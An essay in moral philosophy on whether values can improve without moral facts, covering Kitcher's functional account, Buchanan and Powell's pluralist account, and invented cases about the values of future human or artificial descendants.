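# Moral progress without moral facts, and how to judge the values of our descendants

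## What it means to say that values have improved

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, practices or institutions. Philosophers who write about it usually begin with the abolition of slavery, and Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), adds the emancipation of women and the disappearance of duelling and foot-binding. Few people dispute these examples, but it is less clear what makes them improvements, because many philosophers think there are no moral facts, independent of what people value, for a society to get closer to. Some of them conclude that talk of moral progress is confused. Others have tried to show how morality can improve without such facts.

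The question also concerns the future. Children do not hold exactly the values of their parents, and there is no reason to expect this to stop with us. Our descendants, in the sense used here, are whoever holds values after us and because of us, whether they are human beings or artificial minds. If their values turn out very unlike ours, that could be an improvement, a loss, or just a change. It is less obvious what it means to ask which of these it is if there are no moral facts.

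### Realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, feels or would agree to. For a realist, "slavery is wrong" reports a fact, much as "this diamond is made of carbon" does, and would stay true if every person alive approved of slavery. Philosophers also use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats it as common ground that a realist is anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. This looser sense includes several views that the stricter one excludes.

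Moral anti-realists all deny realism in the strict sense, but their views have little else in common. Error theorists hold that someone who says "slavery is wrong" is trying to state a fact and failing, because nothing has the property of being wrong.

Expressivists hold that someone who says "slavery is wrong" is expressing an attitude or a plan, such as disapproval of slavery or a resolve to oppose it, rather than describing a moral fact. A. J. Ayer held an early, blunt version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, he thought that calling theft wrong was like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. This view has trouble explaining why moral sentences behave like ordinary factual ones. For example, we can say "if slavery is wrong, then so is buying what slaves produce" without expressing disapproval of slavery. Later expressivists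 have put much of their effort into explaining how their view can account for such sentences.

Constructivists accept that the sentence can be true, and say that its truth comes from a suitable procedure or standpoint of reasoning. On this kind of view, slavery is wrong because people who reasoned properly about how to live together could not all accept a principle that permits it. Christine Korsgaard, a leading constructivist, says that realists think a procedure of moral reasoning is correct because it tracks truths that exist independently of it, while she thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Whether this amounts to anti-realism is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, meant constructivism as an alternative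 to both realism and anti-realism. On the strict definition it is anti-realist, since its truths depend on what reasoners would agree to.

Relativists hold that "slavery is wrong" is true or false only relative to something, such as the convictions of a group. The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes it relative to emotions, so that what is wrong for me is what I am disposed to feel disapproval towards. The sentence can then be true when an abolitionist says it and false when a slaveholder who feels no such disapproval says it. A relativist can still be a moral realist, for example by believing that different duties bind different castes as a fact about the universe. Relativism makes moral progress hard to explain when it ties moral truth to the attitudes people happen to have.

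### A change and a standard

Sauer defines moral progress as things improving, morally speaking. To make particular claims precise, he borrows a schema from Dan Egonsson, in which someone has made progress in some respect compared with some other time or group. For example, American society has become less racist over the past fifty years. Sauer points out that this could still mean either that Americans have better values than before or that they live up better to values they already professed. He suspects that most historical progress has been of the second kind. Descendants with unfamiliar values raise the harder question of whether the values themselves are better.

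Calling a change in values "progress" assumes a standard by which the later values are better than the earlier ones. Even a full description of the change does not supply that standard. A historian could record every belief that changed between 1750 and 1900, with dates and causes, and the record would still not include a judgement that any of the changes was an improvement.

Philosophers have sometimes built their own standard into the definition of moral progress. Ruth Macklin proposed in 1977 that one society shows more moral progress than another if it is less tolerant of human suffering, or if it gives more recognition to human dignity and autonomy. Sauer shares both aims but objects, surely rightly, that a person who rejects them has not misunderstood the words "moral progress". A descendant who cared nothing for autonomy could understand our concept of progress and still disagree with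 us about what falls under it, and we would need an argument rather than a definition to settle that disagreement.

A change in values is progress if it is for the better by a given standard, and regress if it is for the worse. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, keeps "regress" for a relapse into an earlier state and uses "decline" for a fall into a new bad one, but here "regress" covers both. Drift is a change that is neither better nor worse by the standard, either because the old and new values are equally good by it or because it has no bearing on the difference. A concern with suffering, for example, has no bearing on whether people prefer long or short funerals. The threat that relativism seems to pose is that all moral change would be what Prinz calls "lateral repositioning", a move among equally acceptable options.

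Judging values by how close they are to ours would make the question of moral progress trivial. The past would always look like progress towards our values, and any future departure from them would count as decline. Prinz thinks much of our satisfaction with history comes from judging this way, and that our values seem better than our ancestors' mainly because we still hold them. A useful account of progress must allow that somebody's values could be better than our own.

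The word "drift" has other uses that are easy to confuse with the one just given. Writers on AI often use "value drift" to mean any departure from present values, good or bad. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety research, defines it as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways that nobody originally intended. The spread of abolitionism through a slaveholding society would be value drift in that sense. A narrower usage appears in an online discussion entitled *value drift threat models*, where values drift when someone extends them to strange situations through some process other than endorsement by the values held in familiar ones. Drift in this sense depends on how the change came about, so the result could be good or bad.

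In biology, drift means random change in how common different gene variants are in a population, which happens because chance affects who leaves offspring. Calling a change in values drift instead means that it made them neither better nor worse. Such a change can have a steady direction and a well-understood cause, and a random change can leave people with better values.

Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of a change affects whether it counts as progress or only as a welcome event. Albersmeier holds that progress must have a direction, which random change lacks. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell imagine deadly infectious diseases dwindling because a change in the natural environment kills off the microbes, without any human effort. They agree that this would be an improvement from the moral point of view but think it strange to call it moral progress. Sauer replies that they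 give no reason for drawing the line there except that they find it important, and he prefers to distinguish a narrow and a wide sense of progress. In the narrow sense, people's moral capacities or concepts have improved, while in the wide sense it is enough that the world has changed in a way that morality gives us reason to welcome. The dispute is harder to dismiss when the unintended change is in a society's values.

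### The Simple Argument

Realists press their case at the point where a standard has to come from somewhere. Albersmeier quotes a textbook version by Andrew Fisher: we no longer send people up chimneys or keep slaves, this looks like movement towards the truth about how the world ought to be, and if realism were false there would be no benchmark for calling it movement forward. Sauer boils such reasoning down to what he calls the Simple Argument:

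1. There is moral progress.
2. Moral progress requires moral facts.
3. Therefore, there are moral facts.

The argument concerns objective moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Its conclusion follows from its two premises, so an anti-realist has to reject one of them. Error theorists can reject the premise that there is moral progress, since they think no moral claim is true, and "abolition was a moral improvement" is a moral claim. Anti-realists who believe in moral progress must deny that it requires objective moral facts.

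Sauer notices that "requires" can mean two things. On a causal reading, moral facts helped cause the progress. Michael Huemer defends a view of this sort, arguing that liberal values have spread partly because they are correct. Historical evidence can count against this claim.

On the other reading, which Sauer calls hermeneutical (having to do with interpretation), we need moral facts to make sense of a change as an improvement, whether or not they helped cause it. He compares them to the laws of logic, which we may need to understand what proper thinking is, though it does not follow that they cause anybody to think. Historical evidence bears much less on this version. Even if it turned out that slavery ended entirely because of slave revolts and falling profits, and not because of moral insight, one could still ask by what measure the world without slavery was better. Sauer takes on the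 hermeneutical reading even though this makes his job harder, since a realist who relies on it has less to prove.

On that reading, the Simple Argument is what philosophers call a transcendental argument, which starts from something everybody grants and works back to what must be true for that thing to be possible. Albersmeier points out that such an argument can only persuade people who grant the starting point, and the anti-realist grants only that some things appear to have got morally better. If "progress" in the first premise means improvement by an objective standard, the anti-realist has not agreed that there is any. If it means improvement by some standard or other, then the claim that only moral facts could provide that standard needs its own argument, and the Simple Argument does not contain one.

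Buchanan and Powell say that judging the abolition of slavery to be progress is no more problematic than judging slavery to be wrong. Anyone who can account for one judgement can account for the other, and nobody needs to settle the debate about moral realism first.

This seems a little hasty. A judgement of progress holds two sets of values to one standard, and when someone makes it about her own past, she admits that what she once relied on to tell right from wrong was itself faulty. That admission easily leads her to think that what she relies on now may be faulty too. Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 1986 that only a realist can take that thought entirely seriously, because only a realist believes in something that even our most carefully considered values could be wrong about. The argument is contestable, and Prinz, for one, denies that judgements of progress always involve such an admission.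 But it is a better argument than the complaint about benchmarks, and it bears directly on our descendants, because to wonder whether their values might be better than ours is to wonder whether ours are mistaken.

Philosophers who deny that moral progress requires moral facts need another standard for judging it. Philip Kitcher's is success in solving the problems of living together. Buchanan and Powell, who take no side on realism, list several kinds of improvement and leave the list open to revision. Expressivists appeal to the values that the person making the judgement endorses, constructivists to a procedure of reasoning, and Prinz to nonmoral merits such as consistency and stability.

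### Four invented cases

It would be hard to choose between these proposals by looking at the abolition of slavery, because their defenders all want to approve of it and have shaped their accounts to allow it. Changes that lead away from values we now hold are a better test. The four examples below are invented and are not forecasts.

In Case A, our descendants give moral standing to minds that people now ignore, including insects and computer programs much simpler than the descendants themselves. The law protects these minds, which is expensive because it rules out some cheap ways of growing food and building machines. Our descendants look back on our indifference much as we look back on slaveholders' indifference.

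The descendants in Case B know everything we know and much more, and their moral views are consistent. But they no longer hold a value that we consider basic, say, individual choice. Many people now think it matters that a person chooses her own work, friends and beliefs, even when someone else would choose better for her. These descendants value choice only when it leads to good results. They have read our books on the subject and can state our reasons accurately, but are not moved by them.

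In Case C, our descendants have needs unlike ours. They may be artificial, with no childhood, hunger or old age. They need energy, materials and one another's cooperation, and they have worked out rules that secure these so well that they live at peace among themselves and seldom cheat. The rules cover only those with the power to help or harm. Others who lack that power, perhaps including people much like us, live alongside them. The descendants bear these others no ill will, but they ignore their interests and take their land when they want it.

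Case D begins with many communities that care about different things. A few put growth first, preferring more members, output and territory to leisure, art or contentment. These communities expand faster than their neighbours and crowd them out. After some generations almost everyone holds the values of growth, having learned them from people who already held them. Nobody imposed the change by conquest or argued for it, and nobody compared the old variety of values with the new uniformity and decided in favour of the new. The people at the end are attached to growth, as people generally are to the values they grew up with, but neither they nor anyone before them has endorsed the change that made those values nearly universal.

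## Kitcher: progress as solving the problem that ethics arose to solve

Chairs and lamps have improved over the centuries by serving people's purposes better, not by coming closer to the truth about chairs and lamps. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher thinks that morality can improve in much the same way. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that human beings invented ethics to deal with a problem in living together, and that they make moral progress when they deal better with that problem and with others that have arisen since.

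He calls this view pragmatic naturalism. As a naturalist, he wants to explain the history of ethics without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving values. As a pragmatist, he follows John Dewey, the American philosopher who held that moral ideas grow out of the conditions of human life. His standard of progress depends on what the original problem was, so his argument starts in prehistory.

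### Altruism and its limits

Kitcher thinks that our remote ancestors lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in groups that include both sexes and all ages, and that animals cannot live like this without psychological altruism. Kitcher (2012) explains the term in *Précis of The Ethical Project* by comparing two situations that differ mainly in whether another animal is present. When the other is present, a psychological altruist's wishes move closer to those it takes the other to have, because of what it perceives and without any expectation of later benefit. An ape that would eat all the fruit if it were alone, but wants its hungry companion to have some, is an altruist on that occasion if it is not seeking a favour in return.

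Few animals are altruistic towards everyone all the time. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) describes an individual's altruism along three dimensions. Intensity is how much weight she gives to another's wishes, range is which others she responds to, and scope is the contexts in which she responds. Together they make up her altruism profile. If a man would give his brother a kidney but cheat him over their father's will, and cares about nobody outside the family, his altruism has high intensity, a narrow range and a scope that leaves out inheritance.

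An altruism failure occurs when someone does not respond to another's wishes or feelings. Chimpanzees often fail one another in this way, because they belong to rival factions or because some reward is too tempting. They then have to make peace, and Kitcher reports that when tension is high they may spend up to six hours a day huddled together, grooming one another for reassurance. Altruism allows them to live in groups, but its limits keep those groups tense and small.

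Kitcher thinks human beings escaped from this predicament by learning to give themselves orders, a capacity he calls normative guidance. In its simplest form, someone thinks "Don't do that!" when about to do something that usually leads to trouble. At first people obeyed out of fear of the rest of the group. Later they also feared unseen ancestors and gods, felt pride in keeping the rules, and so acquired something like a conscience. Kitcher imagines the members of a band sitting down together to agree on the rules, the first of which would have been about sharing food and not starting fights. A small band needed every adult to help defend its territory, so it could not safely ignore anybody's complaints. He relies here on studies of hunter-gatherers such as the !Kung of southern Africa, who go to great lengths to keep their members equal.

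Much of this is admittedly conjecture. For many steps, Kitcher claims only to show how ethics could have developed without revelation or philosophical discovery. A possible story is enough for that, but not for his claim about what ethics was originally for. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the rest of the theory requires that the original function of ethics actually was to remedy altruism failures, and lists other possible functions, such as getting people to avoid poisons and parasites. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) argue that our ancestors already needed normative guidance for language and complex toolmaking long before altruism failures became a pressing problem.

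Kitcher answers that altruism failures were part of all the other problems, since a band whose members do not support one another will do badly at whatever it attempts. This is plausible, but it makes his claim less specific. If any failure to respond to others counts as an altruism failure, almost any difficulty in cooperating will involve one, and it becomes harder to imagine evidence that ethics began as a solution to something else.

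### Progress from, not progress to

Kitcher compares ethics with transport. The original function of transport was to move people more easily and quickly. Motor vehicles did this well, and they created a need for roads, traffic signals, driving lessons and insurance, which people have since improved. Ethics also acquired new functions because the early rules worked. A rule of sharing makes it desirable to have more to share, which encourages people to divide their labour and trade with neighbouring bands. Trade requires some protection for strangers, and specialised work leads people to value qualities such as industry and courage. Eventually people want more than food and safety, and hope to develop their talents and contribute to their society. Widening the range of lives open to people then becomes a function of ethics itself.

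The new function can conflict with the old one. The first rules were meant to secure enough for everyone, but a society that encourages its most talented members to flourish tends to become unequal. Kitcher calls this functional conflict and thinks it explains much of what is hard about ethics.

Kitcher says that functions arise from a problem background, a situation that causes trouble whether or not anyone understands why. The background has a subjective side, because the tensions of early group life frustrated people's wishes. It also has an objective side, because the same situation would have frustrated almost any human being in it, whatever they wanted. Because of the objective side, progress is more than the satisfaction of whatever desires people have. If a society trained its members not to mind being robbed, fewer of them would complain, but the situation would still be one that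 thwarts nearly all human beings.

If ethics arose to solve a problem, we can also measure its progress without an ideal to compare it with. Engineers can tell that a new aircraft improves on an old one without an idea of the perfect aircraft, because they know what was wrong with the old one. Kitcher likewise says that ethics progresses away from problematic states, not to an ideal system. So we could judge our descendants' values without knowing the best possible morality, by asking which of the difficulties they inherited they have reduced and what they gave up to do so.

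That question has a clear answer only if they gave up nothing that matters. Kitcher defines ethical progress as fulfilling the functions of ethics, both original and derived, more thoroughly and efficiently. When functions conflict, he thinks people have to look at the problems from which the functions arose and decide together which package of gains and losses to prefer. He doesn't require that no function suffer, nor does he count a change as progress whenever some function gains, however great the losses. Philosophers can make proposals, as Kitcher does when he argues that the present world has neglected the original function by tolerating vast inequality, but they have no authority to settle the matter.

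### John Woolman's unease

Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker who spent most of his adult life opposing slavery. Woolman's employer once asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a female slave. He complied, and wrote in his journal that he felt "afflicted in his mind". Over the following weeks and months he thought about the episode, discussed it with other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery, some of whom cited Scripture. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after that.

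Kitcher contrasts Woolman's recognition that slavery was wrong with scientific discovery. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays made it glow and how he came to notice. Kitcher finds no comparable explanation of how Woolman detected the wrongness of slavery when thousands of his contemporaries handled slave sales without a qualm. Woolman felt uneasy, but other people had other feelings, and nothing about his unease showed that it was the feeling to trust. There is also no sign that he used a philosopher's procedure for testing principles.

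On Kitcher's reading, Woolman came to see the sale of human beings as an altruism failure. His contemporaries denied that ignoring a slave's wishes was a failure, so he started a conversation about it and kept it going. This was a poor version of the campfire discussions of prehistory, since slaves took no part in it and both sides deferred to a sacred text. Even so, people eventually recognised the neglect of slaves' wishes as a failure. Kitcher locates the progress in this change, which does not require anyone to have detected a moral fact.

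The journal is good evidence that there was no moment of revelation, because a man so attentive to his own religious feelings would surely have recorded one. It is weaker evidence that there was nothing to discover. People who are right about something all their neighbours deny often need a lot of conversation before they trust their own judgment, and this can happen in astronomy as well as in ethics.

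### Truth as what lasts

Kitcher explains moral truth by progress, whereas realists usually explain progress by truth. He can therefore reject the Simple Argument's premise that moral progress requires moral facts. Every rule has a descriptive counterpart, a sentence that states as a fact what the rule commands. The counterpart of "Don't lie!" is "Lying is wrong". A counterpart is true if people would adopt its rule in a progressive change and would keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. Kitcher borrows a phrase from his fellow pragmatist William James, who wrote that truth "happens to an idea".

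His favourite example is honesty. As long as people live together and need information from one another to get what they want, lying to them will generally let them down. A society that dropped its rule against lying would therefore, other things being equal, do worse at what ethics is for. He concludes that some vague generalisation in favour of honesty will survive any number of progressive changes, and so is true. He admits that this assumes certain conditions of human life, since "fully self-sufficient angels" would have no use for ethics.

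Other moral claims may be neither true nor false. Two traditions could settle a functional conflict differently, one giving more weight to equality and the other to developing talent, and both could keep improving forever without agreeing. If so, there is no truth about which was right.

On Kitcher's theory, the truth of our moral beliefs depends partly on what people in the future would keep, but our descendants can still be wrong. If they abandoned honesty because a tyrant found liars useful, the change would count against the truth of our belief in honesty only if it was progressive, and on Kitcher's account it almost certainly would not be.

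### Whether "function" is already a moral word

Critics have suspected that the notion of function relies on hidden moral assumptions. In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, Mantzavinos (2012) imagines a student telling Kitcher that "function" is "crypto-normative" because it sounds like a factual term but brings in a judgement about what ought to happen. If so, Kitcher has read a standard of progress into history rather than derived one from it.

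Kitcher replies by going back to problem backgrounds. Calling the tense life of early groups a problem means that it would thwart almost all human beings or, as he also puts it, normal ones. He accepts that "normal" is a normative word, as it is in medicine. But we don't need moral insight to discover that normal human beings have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and he thinks we can learn what makes human groups fall apart in the same ordinary way. Any norm implicit in "function" is therefore different from the moral conclusion he later draws.

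This seems to answer the charge of trickery, because we can find out what ethics was for, and whether a change helped, without first deciding what is right. But we still need a reason to want ethics to go on doing what it originally did. People have also made thumbscrews better at what they are for, and nobody thinks that made the world better.

### Why an old problem should bind us

Amia Srinivasan, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, asks why solutions devised tens of thousands of years ago should interest people who face climate change and arguments about gender. Kitcher can answer easily enough that our problems grew out of those solutions, as traffic regulations grew out of cars.

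Srinivasan's main objection is that Kitcher confuses two ways of answering why somebody believes something. If we were asked why Sarah thinks it good to keep promises, we could describe how promising evolved, or we could give the reasons Sarah might offer for it. Kitcher explains the progress of women's rights by saying that people learned that women, given the chance, wanted a public life, and that this turned out to be compatible with family life. Srinivasan says that this may or may not be how feminism arose, but that what justifies it is the equality of men and women.

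In *Function and Truth in Ethics*, the philosopher Michael Smith turns this into an argument about moral truth. He thinks that the function Kitcher describes is really to remedy the altruism failures that would interfere with cooperation. Suppose that men, who have more power, can keep women cooperating by treating them as equals in some respects and not in others. A rule that requires only this much equality could then last indefinitely. By Kitcher's definition of truth, it would be false that women are the equals of men, and true only that they are equals as far as cooperation requires. Smith adds that men might be able to concede less if everyone believed in full equality, because women who trusted men to act on that belief would press them less hard, so the false belief would help keep the unequal arrangement stable.

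Kitcher's 2012 replies came before Smith's paper, but they contain the beginning of an answer to it. He compares altruism failures to an infection and social tension to its symptoms, and says that ethics has to treat the underlying cause. If so, a society that keeps women quiet without responding to their wishes has suppressed the symptoms without treating the disease, and it still has progress to make. Buchanan disputes whether Kitcher can say this, and in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* accuses him of moving between two different functions. The comparison does let Kitcher avoid Smith's conclusion, but he must then explain why we should treat a disease that has stopped causing symptoms.

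Kitcher asks whether the original function of ethics has "any enduring hold on us", and he does not claim to prove that it has. He reminds anyone who rejects ethics altogether of the life it rescued our ancestors from, and asks what alternative they have in mind. Others accept ethics but think it has outgrown its first function. Kitcher argues that his own view fits better than theirs with the rest of what we know and care about. He also thinks a good history can reasonably change people's minds, just as chemists reasonably gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, for Lavoisier's new chemistry. Once we see that ethics began with the strains of life in small bands, we may see the present strains between rich and poor countries as the same problem on a larger scale.

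Srinivasan doubts that coherence is enough, because deferring to a dictator can also be a coherent way of settling moral questions. Kitcher does also require that the discussion include everyone, and he developed his account of moral conversation further in 2021. Still, his argument depends on its audience already caring a fair amount about responding to others. Most of us do, so it is a reasonable way to argue with us. It would be less persuasive to descendants who had read the same history and admired their ancestors' ingenuity but no longer cared much about one another's wishes.

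### A realist reading of the same history

Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts nearly all of Kitcher's history of ethics but remains a moral realist. He thinks that situations contain moral affordances, features that offer an opportunity to do something good. A hurt child affords an opportunity to help, whether or not anybody notices. Evolution and upbringing have given us emotions, above all empathy, that help us detect such features and move us to act.

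He cites as evidence research on how children come to accept moral norms as their own. Parents may threaten a child, withdraw their affection, or point out what the child's behaviour has done to someone else, and studies have found that the last method works best. Rottschaefer imagines a girl called Sonia who hits her baby brother. If she learns best by attending to his distress, then the harm itself, and not just her mother's disapproval, helps explain her belief that hitting him is wrong. Woolman's unease would be the same capacity responding to a practice that his society had exempted from it.

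Kitcher replies that Sonia's mother already classes hitting as wrong. Upbringing teaches a child the morality of her community, and it could work equally well whether or not that morality matched any moral reality. Woolman was departing from his community's morality, so he had no such teacher. He may have felt the suffering of slaves keenly, but he needed to know whether it counted morally, and Kitcher does not see how he could learn that from feeling it.

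Kitcher is right that the research on children does not show this, but Rottschaefer never says that empathy is enough. Rottschaefer treats moral emotions as fallible data, and agrees that people need reflection and conversation before they can be confident in a moral conclusion. He and Kitcher could give the same account of Woolman, and would disagree only about whether slavery was already wrong before the conversation began.

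History alone is unlikely to decide between them. Kitcher's strongest point is that we do not need moral facts to explain what Woolman did, but this counts only against the causal reading of the Simple Argument. Srinivasan mentions several realists, including Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, who do not think that moral truths have to correspond to anything in the physical world. They would not expect wrongness to have physical effects, such as making a screen glow. But they still need to explain how Woolman got it right.

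Rottschaefer, a moral realist, holds that moral values are relative to kinds of agents, so that some things are objectively good for human beings. Artificial descendants might be agents of another kind, and different things might be objectively good for them. A realist of this sort could not assume that their departure from our values was a mistake.

### When functional and moral gains come apart

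Sauer accepts that morality has a function and that performing it better has something to do with moral progress, but he doubts that this fully explains moral progress. One of Kitcher's own examples is the reform of an ancient law of retaliation. If a man killed another man's child, the old law required that the killer's child be put to death. The later law punished the killer instead. Everyone agrees that this was an improvement, but Sauer asks what problem it solved, apart from the problem that the old law was wrong.

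Kitcher does have an answer, because the old law ignored the wishes of the child it killed, which is an altruism failure by his definition. But the old law may have kept the peace between the families just as well as the new one. He can count the reform as progress if the purpose of ethics is to respond to people's wishes, but perhaps not if its purpose is to prevent conflict.

Solving a problem is not always progress. Sauer observes that a government could end teenage pregnancy by sterilising all minors. He is objecting to Amanda Roth, who explains moral progress in terms of problem-solving more generally, and Kitcher could reply that such a policy overrides the wishes of everyone it affects. Sauer also reports an objection from Catherine Wilson that is harder for Kitcher to answer. She points out that a society may hold together very well by assigning people to fixed roles, in ways that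 we later recognise as immoral.

Some beings, such as infants, people with severe disabilities and animals, cannot resist being excluded, so excluding them causes no trouble. Buchanan and Powell think that no account like Kitcher's can explain why including them is progress. Sauer suggests that it can at least explain this for infants and people with severe disabilities, because their parents and other relatives will fight on their behalf. That explanation does not cover the insects of Case A, which have no human relatives.

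### Case A: including new minds

Kitcher has discussed animals, in a passage that Smith quotes at length, but nothing like the costly protection of insects and simple programs in Case A. He says that when people domesticated animals, they created something like a society with nonhuman members, and so had reason to extend some of their rules to the animals. They could then gradually come to regard causing pain, or even tolerating it, as an altruism failure if the animal's anatomy, physiology and behaviour resemble those of beings already included. He adds that people who are indifferent to pain live worse lives.

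On this account, the descendants have made progress only if the new minds have wishes or feelings that someone could fail to respond to. For insects, this is a question about nerves and behaviour, and the answer might differ between bees and aphids. The question is harder for programs, which have no anatomy to compare with ours and might have been designed to act distressed. If they feel and want nothing, our descendants are spending heavily to remedy a failure that does not exist. By Kitcher's standard that would be regress, because it leaves less for needs that do exist.

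If the new minds do have wishes, the expense of protecting them still matters. Protecting them rules out cheap ways of growing food, and if the descendants struggle to feed themselves, two functions of ethics conflict. The descendants would have to decide together how much the insects' wishes should weigh against their own, and until they did, there might be no fact about whether the change was progress. If food is plentiful and the protection is only somewhat inconvenient, the case for progress is much stronger.

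Our descendants' horror at our behaviour would not by itself show moral progress. It would show that their values had changed, and slaveholders' descendants might have felt the same horror at abolition if history had gone differently. It would also not be enough that our descendants extend their concern to more beings than we do. Range is one dimension of an altruism profile, and Kitcher says that nothing settles in advance which profile ethics should encourage.

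Smith's objection is strongest here. He notes that we ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain without any effect on how well we cooperate. Insects cannot withhold their cooperation, and a program that stopped cooperating could presumably be replaced with another. If ethics is for removing obstacles to cooperation, then protecting them is at best drift, and the resources it takes make it regress. Kitcher has to say that ethics is for responding to others whether or not they can disrupt cooperation. But he explains why the early bands took account of all their members by saying that the members needed one another, and our descendants may not need these minds at all.

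Kitcher has gone beyond mutual need in one place. He wants the ideal moral conversation to include our descendants, who can neither help nor harm us, though they will at least be able to speak for themselves one day. In a footnote to his replies, he describes a world without altruism failures as one in which nobody would ever perceive others as failing to respond to them properly, because those whose wishes lost out would understand the reasons and identify with them. It is hard to know how to apply this to a bee, which presumably never perceives anyone as failing to respond to it and will never understand a farmer's reasons for spraying the field.

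## Buchanan and Powell: many kinds of progress and a standard open to revision

Insects are awkward for Kitcher's theory because they cannot make trouble for people who ignore them. This does not matter in the theory of Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue against tying progress to any one function, as functionalists like Kitcher do. They also write about the evolution of morality, and they agree with Kitcher that the earliest moralities helped people to cooperate. But they think that morality has outgrown this original function, and that some of its greatest improvements do nothing to serve it.

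Buchanan and Powell take no side on moral realism, so an anti-realist could adopt their account unchanged, provided it holds up whether or not realism is true.

### Ten kinds of progress

A philosopher might choose a moral principle first and then define progress as living up to it better. Buchanan and Powell work in the opposite direction. They collect changes that nearly everyone with broadly liberal views regards as improvements, such as the abolition of slavery, votes for all adults, the rule of law and the end of the cruellest punishments. Then they sort these changes into types:

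1. Better compliance with valid moral norms, as when people refrain from killing strangers because they think it wrong and not just because they fear punishment.
2. Better moral concepts. Once people had the concept of sexual harassment, for example, victims could explain what was wrong with the way others treated them.
3. Better understandings of the virtues, such as an idea of honour that emphasises integrity instead of readiness to avenge insults.
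4. Better moral motivation, as when people feel sympathy for suffering beings in general and not only for their own families.
5. Better moral reasoning, which includes removing inconsistencies and drawing distinctions that matter.
6. Proper demoralisation, in which people rightly stop condemning something, such as interracial marriage or lending money at interest.
7. Proper moralisation, in which people rightly start condemning something, such as duelling or torture.
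8. Better understandings of moral standing and moral status. A being has standing if it matters morally in its own right, and it has a higher status than another if its interests count for more.
9. Better understandings of the nature of morality itself.
10. Better understandings of justice, such as the recognition that we can owe something to people not yet born.

The ninth type of progress, which matters a great deal to Buchanan and Powell, is the move from what they call a strategic conception of morality to a subject-centred one. On the strategic conception, morality is a bargain among people who can help or harm one another, and nobody owes anything to those outside it. They find versions of this idea in Epicurus, Hobbes and the contemporary philosopher David Gauthier. On the subject-centred conception, a being matters because of what it is like in itself, for instance because it can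 suffer or reason, whether or not it has anything to offer or threaten. Reciprocity can still affect how much we owe to a trading partner, but it does not determine who can have a claim on us. Buchanan and Powell take the popularity of human rights as evidence that many people have adopted the subject-centred conception. The descendants in Case C, whose rules cover only those with the power to help or harm, have a strategic morality.

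Most of Buchanan and Powell's book is about inclusivity, but they deny that moral progress consists only in widening the circle of beings that matter, a view that readers often find in Peter Singer. It was progress when people stopped thinking masturbation wrong, for example, but this did not extend moral standing to anyone new. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, still describes the expanding-circle view as the dominant one and argues for a pluralist account instead.

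Buchanan and Powell also care how an improvement comes about. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free men in Roman territory, perhaps only to quell unrest, raise more taxes or recruit more soldiers. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since the fifteenth century, and Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker attribute much of the fall to strong states and growing markets, which gave people selfish reasons to be peaceful. Buchanan and Powell are willing to call such changes moral progress because human motives produced them. They reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that exercise or improve people's moral capacities, such as their ability to reason about right and wrong. They don't count a disease dying out naturally as moral progress in either sense.

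Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, find the robust sense of progress too intellectual. They do not see why a social change must come from explicit moral reasoning to count as progress proper. That is a fair complaint, but Buchanan and Powell also accept the wider sense, and they think the choice between the two makes little difference to the rest of their theory.

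### The argument from error

The list is one part of what Buchanan and Powell call a pluralistic, provisional account, which has four features. It allows that there may be several valid basic moral principles. It counts better compliance with valid norms as progress, where compliance means more than happening to behave as the norm requires. It also recognises types of progress that do not reduce to better compliance. Finally, it treats our present beliefs about which norms are valid, and about what would improve our concepts, virtues and reasoning, as open to revision.

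Buchanan and Powell defend the provisional part of their account by attacking what they call determinate fixed content accounts, which define progress as closer compliance with a definite set of norms that we can already state. People in the past were often wrong about morality, and psychologists have described many biases that lead people to hold on to false beliefs. We have the same biases. Someone who measures all future change by present norms assumes that we no longer make such errors.

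The objection is supposed to hold whatever one thinks about moral facts. A realist who equates progress with compliance with the norms she now accepts must believe that humans have at last become able to discern all the moral facts, which is hard to believe given their past moral errors. Constructivists think that valid norms are those that would emerge from an ideal procedure of reasoning. Nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, so we are partly guessing about which norms would emerge and how close to the ideal we have come.

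A more cautious philosopher could define progress as better compliance with whatever norms are really valid, without claiming to know which they are. Buchanan and Powell admit that the argument from error does not refute this view. They reject it because not all progress is compliance. They doubt, for example, that better motives will ever turn out to be just better compliance. They give a similar reply to functionalists who offer to call their own theories provisional. Those theories would still include the claim that all progress comes down to one thing, which Buchanan and Powell think the ten types refute.

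The argument from error works against realists and constructivists because both believe that moral views can be mistaken. It has much less force against a relativist who thinks that a group's actual attitudes settle what is right for that group, because on that view a group could hardly be wrong about its basic values. So Buchanan and Powell need it to be possible for people to be mistaken about what they care about most, though they don't need moral facts in the realist's sense. Sturgeon thought that only realists could fully explain how such mistakes are possible, so an anti-realist who adopts Buchanan and Powell's account has to show that he was wrong.

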